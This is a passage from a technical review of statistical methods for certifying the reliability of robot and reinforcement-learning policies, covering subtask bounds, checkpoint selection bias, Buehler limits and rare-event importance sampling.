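In their counterexample, the goal lies two steps away. The first step succeeds with probability p and the second always succeeds, so the whole task also succeeds with probability p. The procedure keeps sampling the first step but samples the second so rarely that its interval stays at 0 to 1. The interval for the whole task then runs from 0 to U, the upper limit for p. If the user happens to choose ε = p, the procedure stops when U drops below p. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this eventually happens, so the final interval always excludes the task's true success probability.

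The example is contrived, and Kueffner and colleagues found no existing program based on Hoeffding's inequality that reliably failed in practice, probably because the inequality's margin is so wide. At 95% confidence and p = 0.5, the fluctuations that the law describes reach this margin only after about 10^17 samples. The published results may therefore be correct despite the errors in their proofs. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the tighter Clopper-Pearson interval while keeping the same stopping rule removes this protection.

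Their own approach first divides the error budget among the transitions and then runs a confidence sequence for each. They compared 20 methods on 16 benchmark models, with ten runs per combination. A method's score is the number of samples it needed relative to the best method for each model, averaged over the models:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest, a new test that bets on all outcomes of a transition together | 1.3 |
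| Bets spread evenly over all values of one probability | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson on a grid with doubling gaps | 1.6 |
| Best version of the older procedure, with the budget divided correctly | 5.9 |
| A procedure from 2019, the only earlier one they know to be sound | 50 |

The reported average saving over the previous state of the art is 50 times. This figure compares the 2019 procedure with whichever method did best on each model, which nobody knows in advance. With ValueTest alone, the saving is about 38 times over the 2019 procedure and about 4.5 times over its best corrected version.

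For subtasks, the third row is the most useful. Clopper-Pearson on a grid needed only about a quarter more samples than ValueTest, and any statistics package can compute it. ValueTest's main strength is handling many outcomes without a separate interval for each, so its advantage is smaller for a subtask, which has only two outcomes.

### Testing a new policy in each round

A confidence sequence requires a constant success probability p. Retraining changes p, so the counts have to start again, and each new test has its own chance of a false pass. If ten policies in a row are all just below the requirement and each is tested independently at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

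The risk is much smaller for clearly inadequate policies. If ten policies with p = 0.98 each take the 299-rollout test for r = 0.99, the chance that at least one passes is only 2.4%. The risk is greatest when training stalls just short of the requirement, and a loop that stops at the first pass may then continue for many rounds. The labyrinth's training loop has a similar weakness because it does not adjust for the number of rounds.

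One remedy is to spend the error budget over rounds, with an error of α/(j(j + 1)) in round j. The tester doesn't need to know how many rounds there will be. Each policy depends on the results of earlier rounds, but this does no harm as long as every round uses new rollouts. For r = 0.99 and α = 5%, a zero-failure test has these lengths:

| Round | Error for this round | Rollouts without a failure |
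|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 477 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 637 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 766 |

The test lengthens slowly because its length depends on the logarithm of the error. Spending the budget this way also helps a compositional system because, with probability at least 1 − α, the bounds from all rounds hold simultaneously. The planner can therefore use any of them to change routes or revise the requirement without losing the guarantee.

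If nobody needs a valid bound until training ends, a single final test usually takes fewer rollouts than testing every round. The training loop uses plain success rates for guidance, and then the tester freezes the policy and tests it once on fresh rollouts with the full error budget. For ten rounds of training, running all ten scheduled tests at full length takes 6,230 rollouts. Using 100 rollouts per round for guidance and 299 for a final zero-failure test takes 1,299, or 1,628 if the final test instead uses the 628-rollout plan that allows two failures.

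The difference shrinks if the tester ends each round's test at the first failure. A policy with p near 0.99 fails after about 100 rollouts on average, so nine failed rounds and one pass would take about 1,700 rollouts. But tests that end this early give only rough estimates of the success rate, and the planner relies on accurate ones to decide which subtask to train next.

The final test can also fail, and a team that has used its whole error budget can't just train more and test again. A team that might want a second attempt should treat the final tests as rounds, with 368 rollouts for the first and 477 for the second. The training rounds in between don't count, because the guarantee isn't based on them.

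### Keeping the best checkpoint

A team that picks the checkpoint with the highest observed success rate tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good. Suppose ten checkpoints all have p = 0.98 and each gets 300 rollouts. The best observed success rate among them will be 99.1% on average. If all ten have p = 0.99 instead, the 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the best one will exceed 0.99 about 40% of the time.

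Selection of this kind is common. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to balance on one leg, tests the hundreds of checkpoints from a training run on a benchmark. Success varies widely between neighbouring checkpoints, and the study uses the best-scoring one for all its reported results. Choosing by measured success was sensible because training reward had almost no correlation with it, but the selected score probably overestimates the checkpoint's true success rate. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling cables, also selects checkpoints on the evaluation rollouts themselves and warns that this makes its figures optimistic.

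The size of the effect is hard to measure, because the checkpoint with the best score may really be better. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, found that reporting the best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed training budget raised scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points on average, though some of this gain may be real. A separate test set makes the effect easier to measure. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a robot policy succeeded in 24 of 36 trials on the set used to choose the checkpoint, but in only 18 of 36 on new scenes. Luck may not be the only cause of the drop, since the training data included recordings of the scenes in the selection set.

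One remedy is to divide the error budget among the checkpoints. With ten checkpoints and α = 5%, each bound has a confidence level of 99.5%, and all ten hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The tester can then choose any checkpoint and report its bound. With 300 successes in 300 rollouts, that bound is 0.982 instead of 0.990. Reaching 0.990 would take 528 rollouts without a failure, or 5,280 in total if the tester runs that many for every checkpoint.

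Choosing a checkpoint with a small test and confirming the choice with fresh rollouts usually takes fewer rollouts. Testing ten checkpoints with 100 rollouts each and then running a final zero-failure test takes 1,299 rollouts, as in the training loop. The method of choosing doesn't affect the guarantee, and a poor choice is only more likely to fail the final test, so the tester can use any information that helps. *RACE* (2026), for example, ranks checkpoints by how well they match recordings of successful runs and needs no rollouts. The tester can't add the selection rollouts to the final count, because that would bring the bias back.

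Developers can also take several candidates into the final test. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) looks for the robot team that communicates least while succeeding almost as often as a reference team with full information. It tests the candidates on fresh scenarios and computes simultaneous lower bounds on each candidate's success rate minus the reference team's. Any candidate whose bound is at least −5 percentage points passes, and the study reports the passing candidate that communicates least.

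### Stopping a comparison early

On hardware, even 100 rollouts per checkpoint may be too many to select one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test of whether one policy succeeds more often than another. The tester sets a maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP spreads the error budget evenly over them. Before the first trial, a program computes which pairs of success counts will be decisive at each step.

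One test of STEP used recorded trials of a two-armed robot folding a towel. It compared two checkpoints from the same training run, one after 10,000 training steps and the other after 80,000. The first succeeded in 28 of 50 trials and the second in 46 of 50. With a maximum of 50 trials per checkpoint, STEP would have identified the better one after 19 trials each, saving 62 of the 100 trials. With a maximum of 500, it would have needed 23 each. In simulated data, applying Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample test, after every trial pushed the false positive rate above the 5% limit.

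The saving depends on the gap between the policies' success rates. When two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of this size would require allowing up to about 500 trials per policy. The towel trials repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so their result may not hold for other arrangements.

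Scoring partial progress can shorten such comparisons further. In *Beyond Binary Success*, STEP reduced the total for a set of hardware comparisons from a fixed 500 trials to 376, and a sequential test that scored partial progress reduced it to 286. In simulation, STEP reduced the total from 2,000 to 1,280, and the partial-progress test reduced it to 598.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of checkpoints, so each comparison gets a smaller share of the error budget and needs more rollouts. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by passing the error share of each decided comparison to those still open. On trials of four robot policies, it needed about half as many rollouts as an equal split. If the data cannot separate two policies, *AnyRank* leaves them tied. The leaderboard method used for comparison always gives a complete ranking, and on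 a set of seven policies its order changed as more trials came in.

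## Setting the confidence level of each subtask for a task-level claim

Multiplying subtask bounds to get a bound for a whole route assumes that all of them hold at once. Suppose a route consists of five subtasks in series, and each policy has succeeded in 300 out of 300 rollouts. The tester wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the route succeeds at least 95% of the time. The 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound for each subtask is 0.990, and the five bounds multiply to 0.951, which is above the target. However, the chance that all five bounds hold may be as low as 75%, or about 77% if the five tests are independent, so the multiplication does not establish the claim with 95% confidence.

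### Splitting the error budget

The standard correction uses the union bound, also known as Bonferroni's inequality. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related. If the bound for subtask i has an error of α_i, then

P(at least one L_i exceeds p_i) ≤ α_1 + α_2 + … + α_m.

Setting α_i = α/m for each of the m subtasks makes the α_i sum to α, so all the lower bounds L_i hold together with probability at least 1 − α. When they do, p_1 × … × p_m is at least L_1 × … × L_m. If each p_i is the success probability from the worst entry state of subtask i, then by Theorem 1 the product of the L_i is also a lower bound on the success probability of the whole task.

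In the example, a budget of 5% allows 1% for each of the five subtasks. The Clopper-Pearson bound for a subtask with no failures falls to 0.985, and the product of the five bounds is 0.926, so the route doesn't pass. With Hoeffding bounds, the product would be only 0.632.

The higher confidence level is not the main reason why long routes are hard to certify. A zero-failure test at 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many rollouts as one at 95%, and 99.9% is enough for fifty subtasks. The required success probability matters much more, because it has to rise with the length of the route:

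| Subtasks | Confidence for each | Flawless rollouts each, if r = 0.99 | r needed for a route of 0.95 | Flawless rollouts each, for that r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 | 0.950 | 59 |
| 5 | 99% | 459 | 0.990 | 449 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 528 | 0.995 | 1,033 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 688 | 0.999 | 6,734 |

Multiplying the bounds works only because each p_i is the probability that a subtask succeeds once it has started. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, instead uses the probability that a component satisfies a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, so a component that rarely starts can satisfy its contract in nearly every run. If the first assumption always holds and each guarantee supplies the next component's assumption, the safe calculation is to add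 the failure probabilities. For example, if five contracts each fail in at most 1% of runs, the route fails in at most 5%.

### Which subtasks count

Here, m counts every subtask whose bound could enter the claim, which may be more than the number on the final route. In the labyrinth, the planner switched from a route of four subtasks to a detour of five others after seeing test results, so all nine could have appeared in the claim. If the planner was free to use any of the labyrinth's twelve subtasks, m is 12.

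Counting all twelve subtasks lowers the bound in the example from 0.926 to 0.913, but leaving out the alternatives would be worse. If two routes share no subtasks and the claim for each has a 5% chance of being false, a planner that reports whichever route passes can be wrong almost 10% of the time. A team can keep m at 5 by choosing the route from rough estimates and then testing only that route's five subtasks on fresh rollouts, as it would to confirm a checkpoint.

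Running one subtask several times doesn't increase m. If a route uses the same corridor policy five times, the policy's bound enters the product five times, but only one bound can be wrong. After 300 rollouts of the policy without a failure, the tester can claim a success probability of at least 0.990^5 = 0.951 for this route at the full 95% confidence.

An algorithm that discovers its model while sampling can't know m in advance. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) divides the budget over every transition in the part of the model explored so far, whether or not the final plan uses it. If the algorithm doesn't know how many outcomes an action has, it assumes the largest possible number, which is 20 if no outcome has a probability below 0.05. It repeats the calculation after each round of simulation, with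 half the previous round's budget.

A split made this way can support claims about many tasks. Neary and colleagues reused trained policies in several new labyrinths. In one of them, their algorithm correctly predicted that its planned route would meet the requirement before the agent had taken a step there. That prediction used plain success rates. If the tester computes split bounds instead, claims about any number of such labyrinths all hold at once with 95% confidence, because they depend on the same set of bounds. This covers only new arrangements of tested subtasks. A claim about a newly drawn task, as in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, must also account for the random sampling of tasks.

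### Unequal shares and independent tests

The subtasks' shares of α don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to α and the tester sets them before seeing the results. Ashok and colleagues note that equal shares don't produce equal margins, because the margin also depends on the number of samples.

When every rollout succeeds, the product of the bounds is largest if each share is proportional to 1/n_i, so a subtask with few rollouts gets more of the error budget. Suppose one of the five subtasks is slow to reset and gets only 60 rollouts, while the others get 300 each. Equal shares of 1% give a bound of 0.871 for the route. Giving 2.8% to the slow subtask and 0.56% to each of the others raises it to 0.879. The improvement is small because the bound depends on each share only through its logarithm.

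If the subtasks are tested independently, each one's share can be slightly larger. The chance that all the bounds hold is then at least the product of their confidence levels, so each level only needs to be (1 − α)^(1/m). For five subtasks, the share rises from 1% to 1.02%, and the bound for the route rises from 0.9261 to 0.9264. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that this saved about 1% of the samples on a set of benchmark models. Their Lemma 3 presents the formula as a limit on the joint confidence, but it is the level that each separate estimate needs.

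### Leaving out probabilities that don't affect the result

Meggendorfer and colleagues found much larger savings by giving no budget to probabilities that can't change the answer. In a model with known possible transitions, these include:

- The probability of an action's only possible outcome, which is always 1.
- One of the probabilities if an action has two outcomes, because a bound on the other determines it.
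- All probabilities in states from which the goal is certain or impossible regardless of their values.
- The probabilities inside a region where the agent can move around indefinitely without risk of leaving. It will eventually reach every state in the region, so these probabilities don't affect whether it can reach the goal.

They also merge consecutive steps. If the model can enter a state in only one way, only the product of the probabilities of entering and leaving that state affects the result, so the algorithm can estimate that product directly.

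Merging consecutive steps is probably the most useful of these ideas for subtasks. If two policies always run one after the other, the tester can treat them as a single subtask, which lowers m and removes a factor from the product. The region rule is less useful because it assumes unlimited time, and subtasks have time limits.

In the benchmarks, merging steps reduced the number of samples needed to estimate a whole model by a factor of 1.23 on average and about 2 at best. The savings were much larger when the algorithm also knew the goal. On nine problems, all the improvements together, including narrower intervals than Hoeffding's, matched the precision of the usual method with between less than 1% and 54% of its samples, and with less than a tenth on six of the nine. These figures come from models with many transitions that have no effect on the goal, so a route of five necessary subtasks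 leaves less room to reduce the number of samples.

### Five records and several answers

Even a well-chosen split leaves most of the evidence unused. The table shows the 95% lower bound on the success probability of the five-subtask route under different methods, with 300 rollouts per subtask. The first row is the product of the success rates, which has no confidence level.

| Method | No failures | One failure in each subtask | Three failures in each subtask |
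|---|---|---|---|
| Product of success rates | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.951 |
| Hoeffding, split budget | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.598 |
| Clopper-Pearson, split budget | 0.926 | 0.895 | 0.845 |
| Clopper-Pearson, no split | 0.951 | 0.924 | 0.878 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.911 |
| Buehler limit | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.925 |

With no failures, the data easily support a claim of 0.95, although the split bounds fall short of it. With one failure per subtask, only the Buehler limit reaches 0.95. With three failures per subtask, as in the labyrinth example with 297 successes, no method's bound reaches it.

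The split bound is low because it allows for a very unlikely case. A policy with p_i = 0.985 has a 1% chance of succeeding in all 300 rollouts. For the route's success probability to be as low as 0.926, all five policies would have to be this poor and still succeed in every rollout. If the tests are independent, the chance of five such policies doing so is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion.

### Artificial full runs

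The tester can combine the five records by treating the first rollouts of all five subtasks as one artificial run of the whole route, the second rollouts as another, and so on up to the 300th. An artificial run succeeds if all five of its rollouts succeeded, and the chance of that is p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4 × p_5, the quantity the tester wants to bound. All 300 artificial runs succeed, so the ordinary Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0.990.

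With one failure in each subtask, the five failures will usually fall into five different artificial runs, leaving 295 successes in 300 and a bound of 0.965. If two failures share a run, the bound is slightly higher. The tester has to fix the pairing before looking at the results, because rearranging the rollouts to put failures together would invalidate the guarantee.

Combining rollouts into artificial runs doesn't improve the bound when a route repeats the same subtask. If a route runs one policy five times, each artificial run needs five separate rollouts, so 300 rollouts make only 60 artificial runs and the bound is still 0.951.

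The rollouts of different subtasks must also be independent of one another, which the union bound does not require. A tester could easily break this condition by using random seeds 1 to 300 for every subtask. In the worst case, all five policies would fail on the same seeds. Suppose each policy has p = 0.997, so the route succeeds 98.5% of the time. A tester who sees five flawless records would claim 0.990 for the route, which is above the true 0.985. The chance of this is about 1% if the tests are independent, but 41% if the policies always fail on the same seeds. Using separate seeds for each subtask prevents this in simulation. On hardware, it makes sense to test the subtasks in different sessions or return to the split.

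Elements tested separately can still depend on one another in the finished system. In *Confidence bounds for the reliability of a system from subsystem data*, Hryniewicz simulated such systems and found that bounds assuming independent elements performed unsatisfactorily, even though the data came from separate tests. In a chain of policies, the worst-case requirement in Theorem 1 covers such dependence. If the tester has measured only averages over entry states, neither the artificial runs nor the split bounds correct for the dependence.

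### Buehler's construction

Artificial runs depend on an arbitrary pairing, and they ignore extra rollouts if some subtasks have more than others. A method that Robert Buehler published in 1957 avoids both problems. It works much like Clopper-Pearson, but with several unknown probabilities:

1. Before the test, rank all possible combinations of success counts from the weakest to the strongest evidence of reliability, for instance by the product of the success rates.
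2. After the test, consider every possible set of true probabilities (p_1, …, p_m). For each, compute the chance of a result that ranks at least as high as the observed one.
3. Reject every set for which this chance is α or less.
4. For each remaining set, compute the reliability of the whole system. The lowest value is the Buehler limit.

The limit can be too high only if the procedure rejects the true set of probabilities. This happens only when the observed result is among the highest-ranked results, which have a total probability of at most α under the true set. The limit is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − α. For a single subtask, it equals the Clopper-Pearson bound. *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) proves that no valid lower bound that follows the same ranking is higher for any result.

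If every rollout of every subtask succeeds, the probability of the observed result is p_1^n_1 × … × p_m^n_m. For a given route reliability, this is largest when the subtask with the fewest rollouts causes all the failures. The lower confidence limit is therefore α^(1/n), where n is the smallest number of rollouts. With 300 rollouts for each subtask, the limit is 0.990. With 60 for one subtask and 300 for each of the other four, it is 0.951, compared with 0.879 for the best split of α among the subtasks.

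When there are failures, a short calculation called the Lindstrom-Madden rule comes close to the Buehler limit:

1. Compute the failure rate of the whole route from the success rates. For one failure in each of five subtasks, it is 1 − (299/300)^5 = 0.01656.
2. Multiply it by the smallest number of rollouts, which gives 4.97 failures. This is also the average number of failed artificial runs if the pairing is random.
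3. Use the Clopper-Pearson formula with this number of failures. The Beta distribution accepts fractions, so in a spreadsheet the bound is BETA.INV(0.05, 295.03, 5.97) = 0.965.

Harris and Soms prove that the rule never gives a value above the Buehler limit when the ranking uses the product of the success counts. If the computed number of failures is a whole number, the two are equal. Otherwise, rounding it down gives an upper limit on the error. In this example, the Buehler limit lies between 0.965 and 0.970, and for three failures in each subtask it lies between 0.925 and 0.928. The table above shows the lower end of each range.

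In the table, the unsplit Clopper-Pearson products are all below the Buehler limits. The data therefore support the 0.951 that the tester claimed at the start, but the tester's argument for it was wrong. The product can be a correct lower bound even when one of the five subtask bounds is wrong, so its confidence may be higher than 77%. Multiplying unsplit bounds doesn't prove that it is, and the method offers no protection when a planner also chooses among routes.

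The Buehler limit also needs an adjustment if the planner chooses the route after seeing the data. The tester then has to divide the error budget among the candidate routes. With two candidates and no recorded failures, each limit is 0.988.

### Reporting the result of an unfinished search

The last step of Buehler's method is to find the lowest reliability among the remaining sets of probabilities. A computer search that stops early will report a value that is too high, and a lower confidence bound must never err in that direction. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) demonstrates the problem at 90% confidence with two components in series, one that passed all six of its tests and one that passed all eight.

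The correct limit is 0.1^(1/6) = 0.681. Suppose the search stops at the pair (0.85, 0.85), which is a legitimate candidate because it produces a flawless record with probability 0.103, just above the allowed 0.1. The reported bound is then 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. If the components' true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the system's reliability is 0.72, so this bound is false. This system produces a flawless record 11.3% of the time, and the procedure would report a false bound each time. The procedure's confidence is therefore at most 88.7% instead of 90%.

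Published tables may contain errors of this kind. Harris and Soms compared eight upper limits on a combined failure rate from a 1976 report by Johns with their own limits. Three of Johns's limits were lower than any correct answer could be. One was 5.24, but the smallest possible value was 5.56. Harris and Soms don't explain the cause, but a search that stopped before reaching the maximum would produce limits that are too low.

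Li's algorithm divides the space of possible probabilities into boxes. For each box, it calculates the lowest reliability and the highest chance of a result at least as good as the observed one. It discards a box if that highest chance is too small, and splits the remaining boxes into smaller ones. The lowest reliability across all remaining boxes is a valid lower bound at every stage, so the user can stop at any time, though stopping early leaves the bound lower than necessary.

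These are the 90% limits for Li's two sets of results:

| Tests passed | Clopper-Pearson, split budget | Clopper-Pearson, no split | Li's certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 and 8 of 8 | 0.417 | 0.511 | 0.681 |
| 4 of 6 and 7 of 8 | 0.144 | 0.198 | 0.315 |

At the start of each calculation, the best candidate was already close to the right answer, while the certified limit was still zero. The difficult part is proving that no worse candidate exists, which took 2,904 subdivisions and about 0.3 seconds for the second row. Li also tried adding random searches for better candidates, but they only made the calculation slower.

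Li tested the algorithm only on systems with one or two components and named the number of components as the main obstacle. One general version of the method stores a coefficient for every combination of counts in each box. Five components with eight tests each need 59,049 coefficients, and five subtasks with 300 rollouts each would need about 2.5 trillion. The Lindstrom-Madden rule is more practical for a route of that length.

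The limit also depends on the ranking, which the tester has to choose in advance. Li shows that if the tester compares several rankings after seeing the data and reports the highest limit, the error budget must cover them all. *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) gives examples in which the ranking makes the bounds wider as the estimated reliability rises. The limits are still valid in these cases, but two test results may be hard to compare.

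### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian calculation can bound the product of the subtask success probabilities without splitting the allowed error among the subtasks. If each success probability has a uniform prior, its distribution after 300 successes in 300 rollouts is Beta(301, 1). A program draws a value for each of the five subtasks, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. In the example, 95% of the products are above 0.970, so given the prior and the data, the route's success probability exceeds 0.970 with a probability of 95%. This does not guarantee how often the method is right for a particular true value.

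Uniform priors on the subtasks are extremely pessimistic about the whole route, even though they look neutral. Before any test, they imply an even chance that a route of five subtasks succeeds less than 1% of the time, and only about three chances in a billion that it succeeds at least 95% of the time. The effect grows with the number of subtasks. If the designer divides the same route into ten subtasks, each with 300 rollouts and no failures, the Bayesian bound drops to 0.949, while the Buehler limit stays at 0.990.

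One remedy is to choose subtask priors that imply a uniform prior on the success probability of the whole route. For the five flawless records, this raises the bound to 0.990, almost the same as the Buehler limit. The negative log-gamma distribution can supply such priors. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, cites this distribution and also describes a simulation method for updating a prior on the whole system when only whole-system test data are available.

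A similar choice arises in a method by Leemis that bootstraps, or repeatedly resamples, the component test data. Resampling a flawless record always produces another flawless record, so a system whose components never failed in testing would get a lower bound of 1. Leemis avoids this by drawing the reliability of such components from a beta distribution. The bound then depends on that distribution's parameters, much as a Bayesian bound depends on the prior.

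For a safety claim, the Buehler limit or the split is easier to defend, because neither requires the reader to accept a prior.

### Testing the whole task instead

For a single fixed route, the simplest test is to run the whole task. If 59 full runs all succeed, the task's success probability is at least 0.95 with 95% confidence. This test needs only one bound, so the allowed error probability doesn't have to be split among subtasks. The table compares this test with subtask tests for the five-subtask route. The last column gives the chance of passing if every policy has p = 0.998, which makes the route's true success probability 0.990.

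| Test | Flawless trials needed | Subtask executions | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runs | 59 runs | 295 | 55% |
| Subtask tests, Buehler limit | 59 per subtask | 295 | 55% |
| Subtask tests, split Clopper-Pearson | 449 per subtask | 2,245 | 1% |

A full run executes five subtasks, so the first two tests take about the same amount of simulation. The split needs more than seven times as much, and a good system will almost certainly fail at least once during testing. A plan that allows failures would improve the system's chances of passing but would require even more rollouts.

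Full runs also avoid several assumptions. The tester doesn't need a bound for the worst entry state or a proof that each subtask's exit conditions fit the next one's entry conditions. The full runs must be independent of one another, but the tester doesn't have to assume that tests of different subtasks are. A full run also tests the mechanism that switches between policies. When the agent sees only camera images, something has to detect that it has reached an exit state, and Neary and colleagues assume that this detection works. A fault in it would not show up in tests where the test software decides when each subtask has ended.

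Subtask tests still have advantages over full runs. Their results carry over to other routes, and a team can run as many trials of a weak subtask as it needs. If the team retrains one policy, it has to repeat only that policy's test, provided the entry and exit conditions stay the same, whereas any change makes all earlier full runs obsolete. The team may also want to test a policy separately before sending a robot through a hazardous room 59 times.

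The split is more attractive when there are many routes. If a planner can choose among hundreds of routes, testing them with full runs would require a separate set for each, while twelve subtask bounds cover them all. The Buehler limit lacks this advantage because the tester has to calculate it for each route and share the budget among them.

Many teams will have test data for both the individual subtasks and the full task. *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* (Maranzano and Spall, 2024) combines the two by finding the component reliabilities that make all the observed results most probable. Its examples are an aircraft-missile system and a reactor cooling system. The method gives a confidence region as well as an estimate. If every trial succeeds, however, the estimated reliability is exactly 1, and a region based on the usual normal approximation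 would have zero width, as the Wald interval does.

A cruder way to combine full runs and subtask tests keeps the guarantee for any sample size. The tester computes a lower bound from each, allots half the error budget to each bound, and reports the higher of the two. Splitting the budget raises the number of flawless full runs needed to establish a success probability of at least 0.95 from 59 to 72.

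## Certifying subtasks that fail rarely

A few hundred rollouts are enough to test a policy that is allowed to fail once in 100 attempts. If a whole task is allowed to fail only once in 1,000 runs, each subtask has to be so reliable that a few hundred rollouts will usually produce no failures.

### The rule of three

If a policy succeeds in all n rollouts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure probability q is the solution of (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is approximately

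q ≤ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n rollouts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. For example, 3,000 flawless rollouts support a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 support 1 in 10,000. The exact bound is always slightly below 3/n, so the approximation is safe to use. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. At 95% confidence, it rises to about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

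The rule gives only an upper bound on q. A policy that fails once in 10,000 rollouts and one that fails once in a million will both usually complete 3,000 rollouts without a failure, so the tester has to observe failures to tell them apart. The standard error of an observed failure rate is √(q(1 − q)/n), and dividing by q gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(nq). Since nq is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/q rollouts. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 rollouts, that is 100,000 rollouts, and the 95% interval still extends about 20% above and below the estimate.

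### Ten subtasks and one failure in a thousand

Suppose a task consists of ten subtasks in series, and the tester wants to claim with 95% confidence that the task fails at most once in 1,000 runs. Each subtask may then fail about once in 10,000 rollouts. If the tester divides the 5% error probability equally among the subtasks, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, and the zero-failure formula gives 52,957 rollouts per subtask. If the tester instead pairs the rollouts of the ten subtasks into artificial full runs, 2,995 per subtask are enough. At ten seconds per rollout, testing all ten subtasks nonstop takes about 61 days with the first method and about three and a half days with the second.

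The split needs almost 18 times as many rollouts. The higher confidence level accounts for a factor of only 1.8. The remaining factor of ten arises because the split tests each subtask separately against its own small share of the failure probability, without using the joint evidence from all ten. When failures are rare, the chance that n rollouts of each subtask all succeed is about e^(−nQ), where Q is the sum of the ten failure probabilities. This chance doesn't depend on how Q is divided among the subtasks, so 3,000 rollouts of each are enough to reject Q = 0.001.

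The next table shows what a single failure does to each figure.

| | Split budget | Paired rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless rollouts per subtask | 52,957 | 2,995 |
| Bound on task failure after one failure | 0.00104 | 0.00158 |
| Rollouts per subtask if the plan allows one failure | about 74,300 | about 4,740 |

With the split, the plan in the last row allows one failure in each subtask. With pairing, it allows one in total.

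One failure weakens the paired result more than the split result, because it raises the bound on the whole task's failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of rollouts. In the split test, it raises only the bound for the subtask in which it occurred. But the split test needs so many more rollouts that a failure is much more likely. If a system is ten times better than required, with each policy failing once in 100,000 rollouts, it has a 74% chance of passing the paired test with no failures and a 0.5% chance of passing the split test with none. With the plans that allow a failure, the chances are 92% and 15%.

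Pairing requires the rollouts of different subtasks to be independent, and it doesn't help when a single subtask has to be extremely reliable. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes three million rollouts without a failure, however the tester arranges them. Two techniques from rare-event simulation make failures common so that the tester can learn more from each rollout.

### Importance sampling

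The first technique changes the conditions under which the policy runs and then corrects for the change.

1. Write down the nominal distribution, the one that describes how often each condition occurs in use.
2. Choose a proposal distribution under which the conditions that lead to failure are more common.
3. Run the rollouts under the proposal. Give each one a weight w, the nominal probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the proposal.
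4. Add up the weights of the failed rollouts and divide by the total number of rollouts.

Suppose the floor is wet in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, and a policy fails on 20% of wet floors and never on dry ones. Its failure probability is 0.0002, and plain sampling needs about 500,000 rollouts to measure it with a relative standard error of 10%. A tester who makes the floor wet in half of all rollouts needs only 900, of which about 450 have a wet floor and about 90 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 90 × 0.002/900 = 0.0002.

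The best proposal would draw only conditions that lead to failure, in their nominal proportions. Every rollout would then fail with the same weight, q, so the estimate would have no error. But a tester would already need to know q to write down this distribution. In practice, the proposal comes from a guess or from a model trained on earlier failures, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the proposal is.

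Suppose the same policy also fails on 1 in 5,000 dry floors, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure probability is then about 0.0004. The 900 rollouts include about 450 on dry floors, and there is a 91% chance that none of these fails. If none does, the tester will report about 0.0002, half the true value, with a relative standard error of 10%. If a dry-floor rollout does fail, its weight is almost 2, and it adds 0.0022 to the estimate. The method is still correct on average, but most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. If the proposal never produced a dry floor, the estimates would be too low on average as well.

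### Consistent results that are too low

Gao and Karniadakis (2025) demonstrate this kind of error in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, using a mathematical test problem with two random inputs and three separate failure regions. They examine a standard method that builds its proposal in rounds. Each round draws 1,000 samples and fits a mixture of simple distributions to all of them, giving more weight to those closer to failure. The next round samples from this mixture. The table shows the method's results with a mixture of three distributions. A higher threshold makes failure rarer. Each row summarises 50 repetitions, and the reference value comes from 100 million plain samples.

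| Threshold | Error of the average estimate | Spread between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4% | 60.7% |
| 3.5 | 15.1% | 32.4% |
| 4.0 | 22.6% | 18.3% |
| 4.5 | 24.2% | 7.4% |

As failures become rarer, the estimates become less accurate even though they agree more closely with one another. The samples miss the third region, so the estimates are almost certainly too low. At the highest threshold, a typical estimate plus two standard deviations would still be about 13% below the true value. Many testers would repeat the analysis as a check, but the similar results would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

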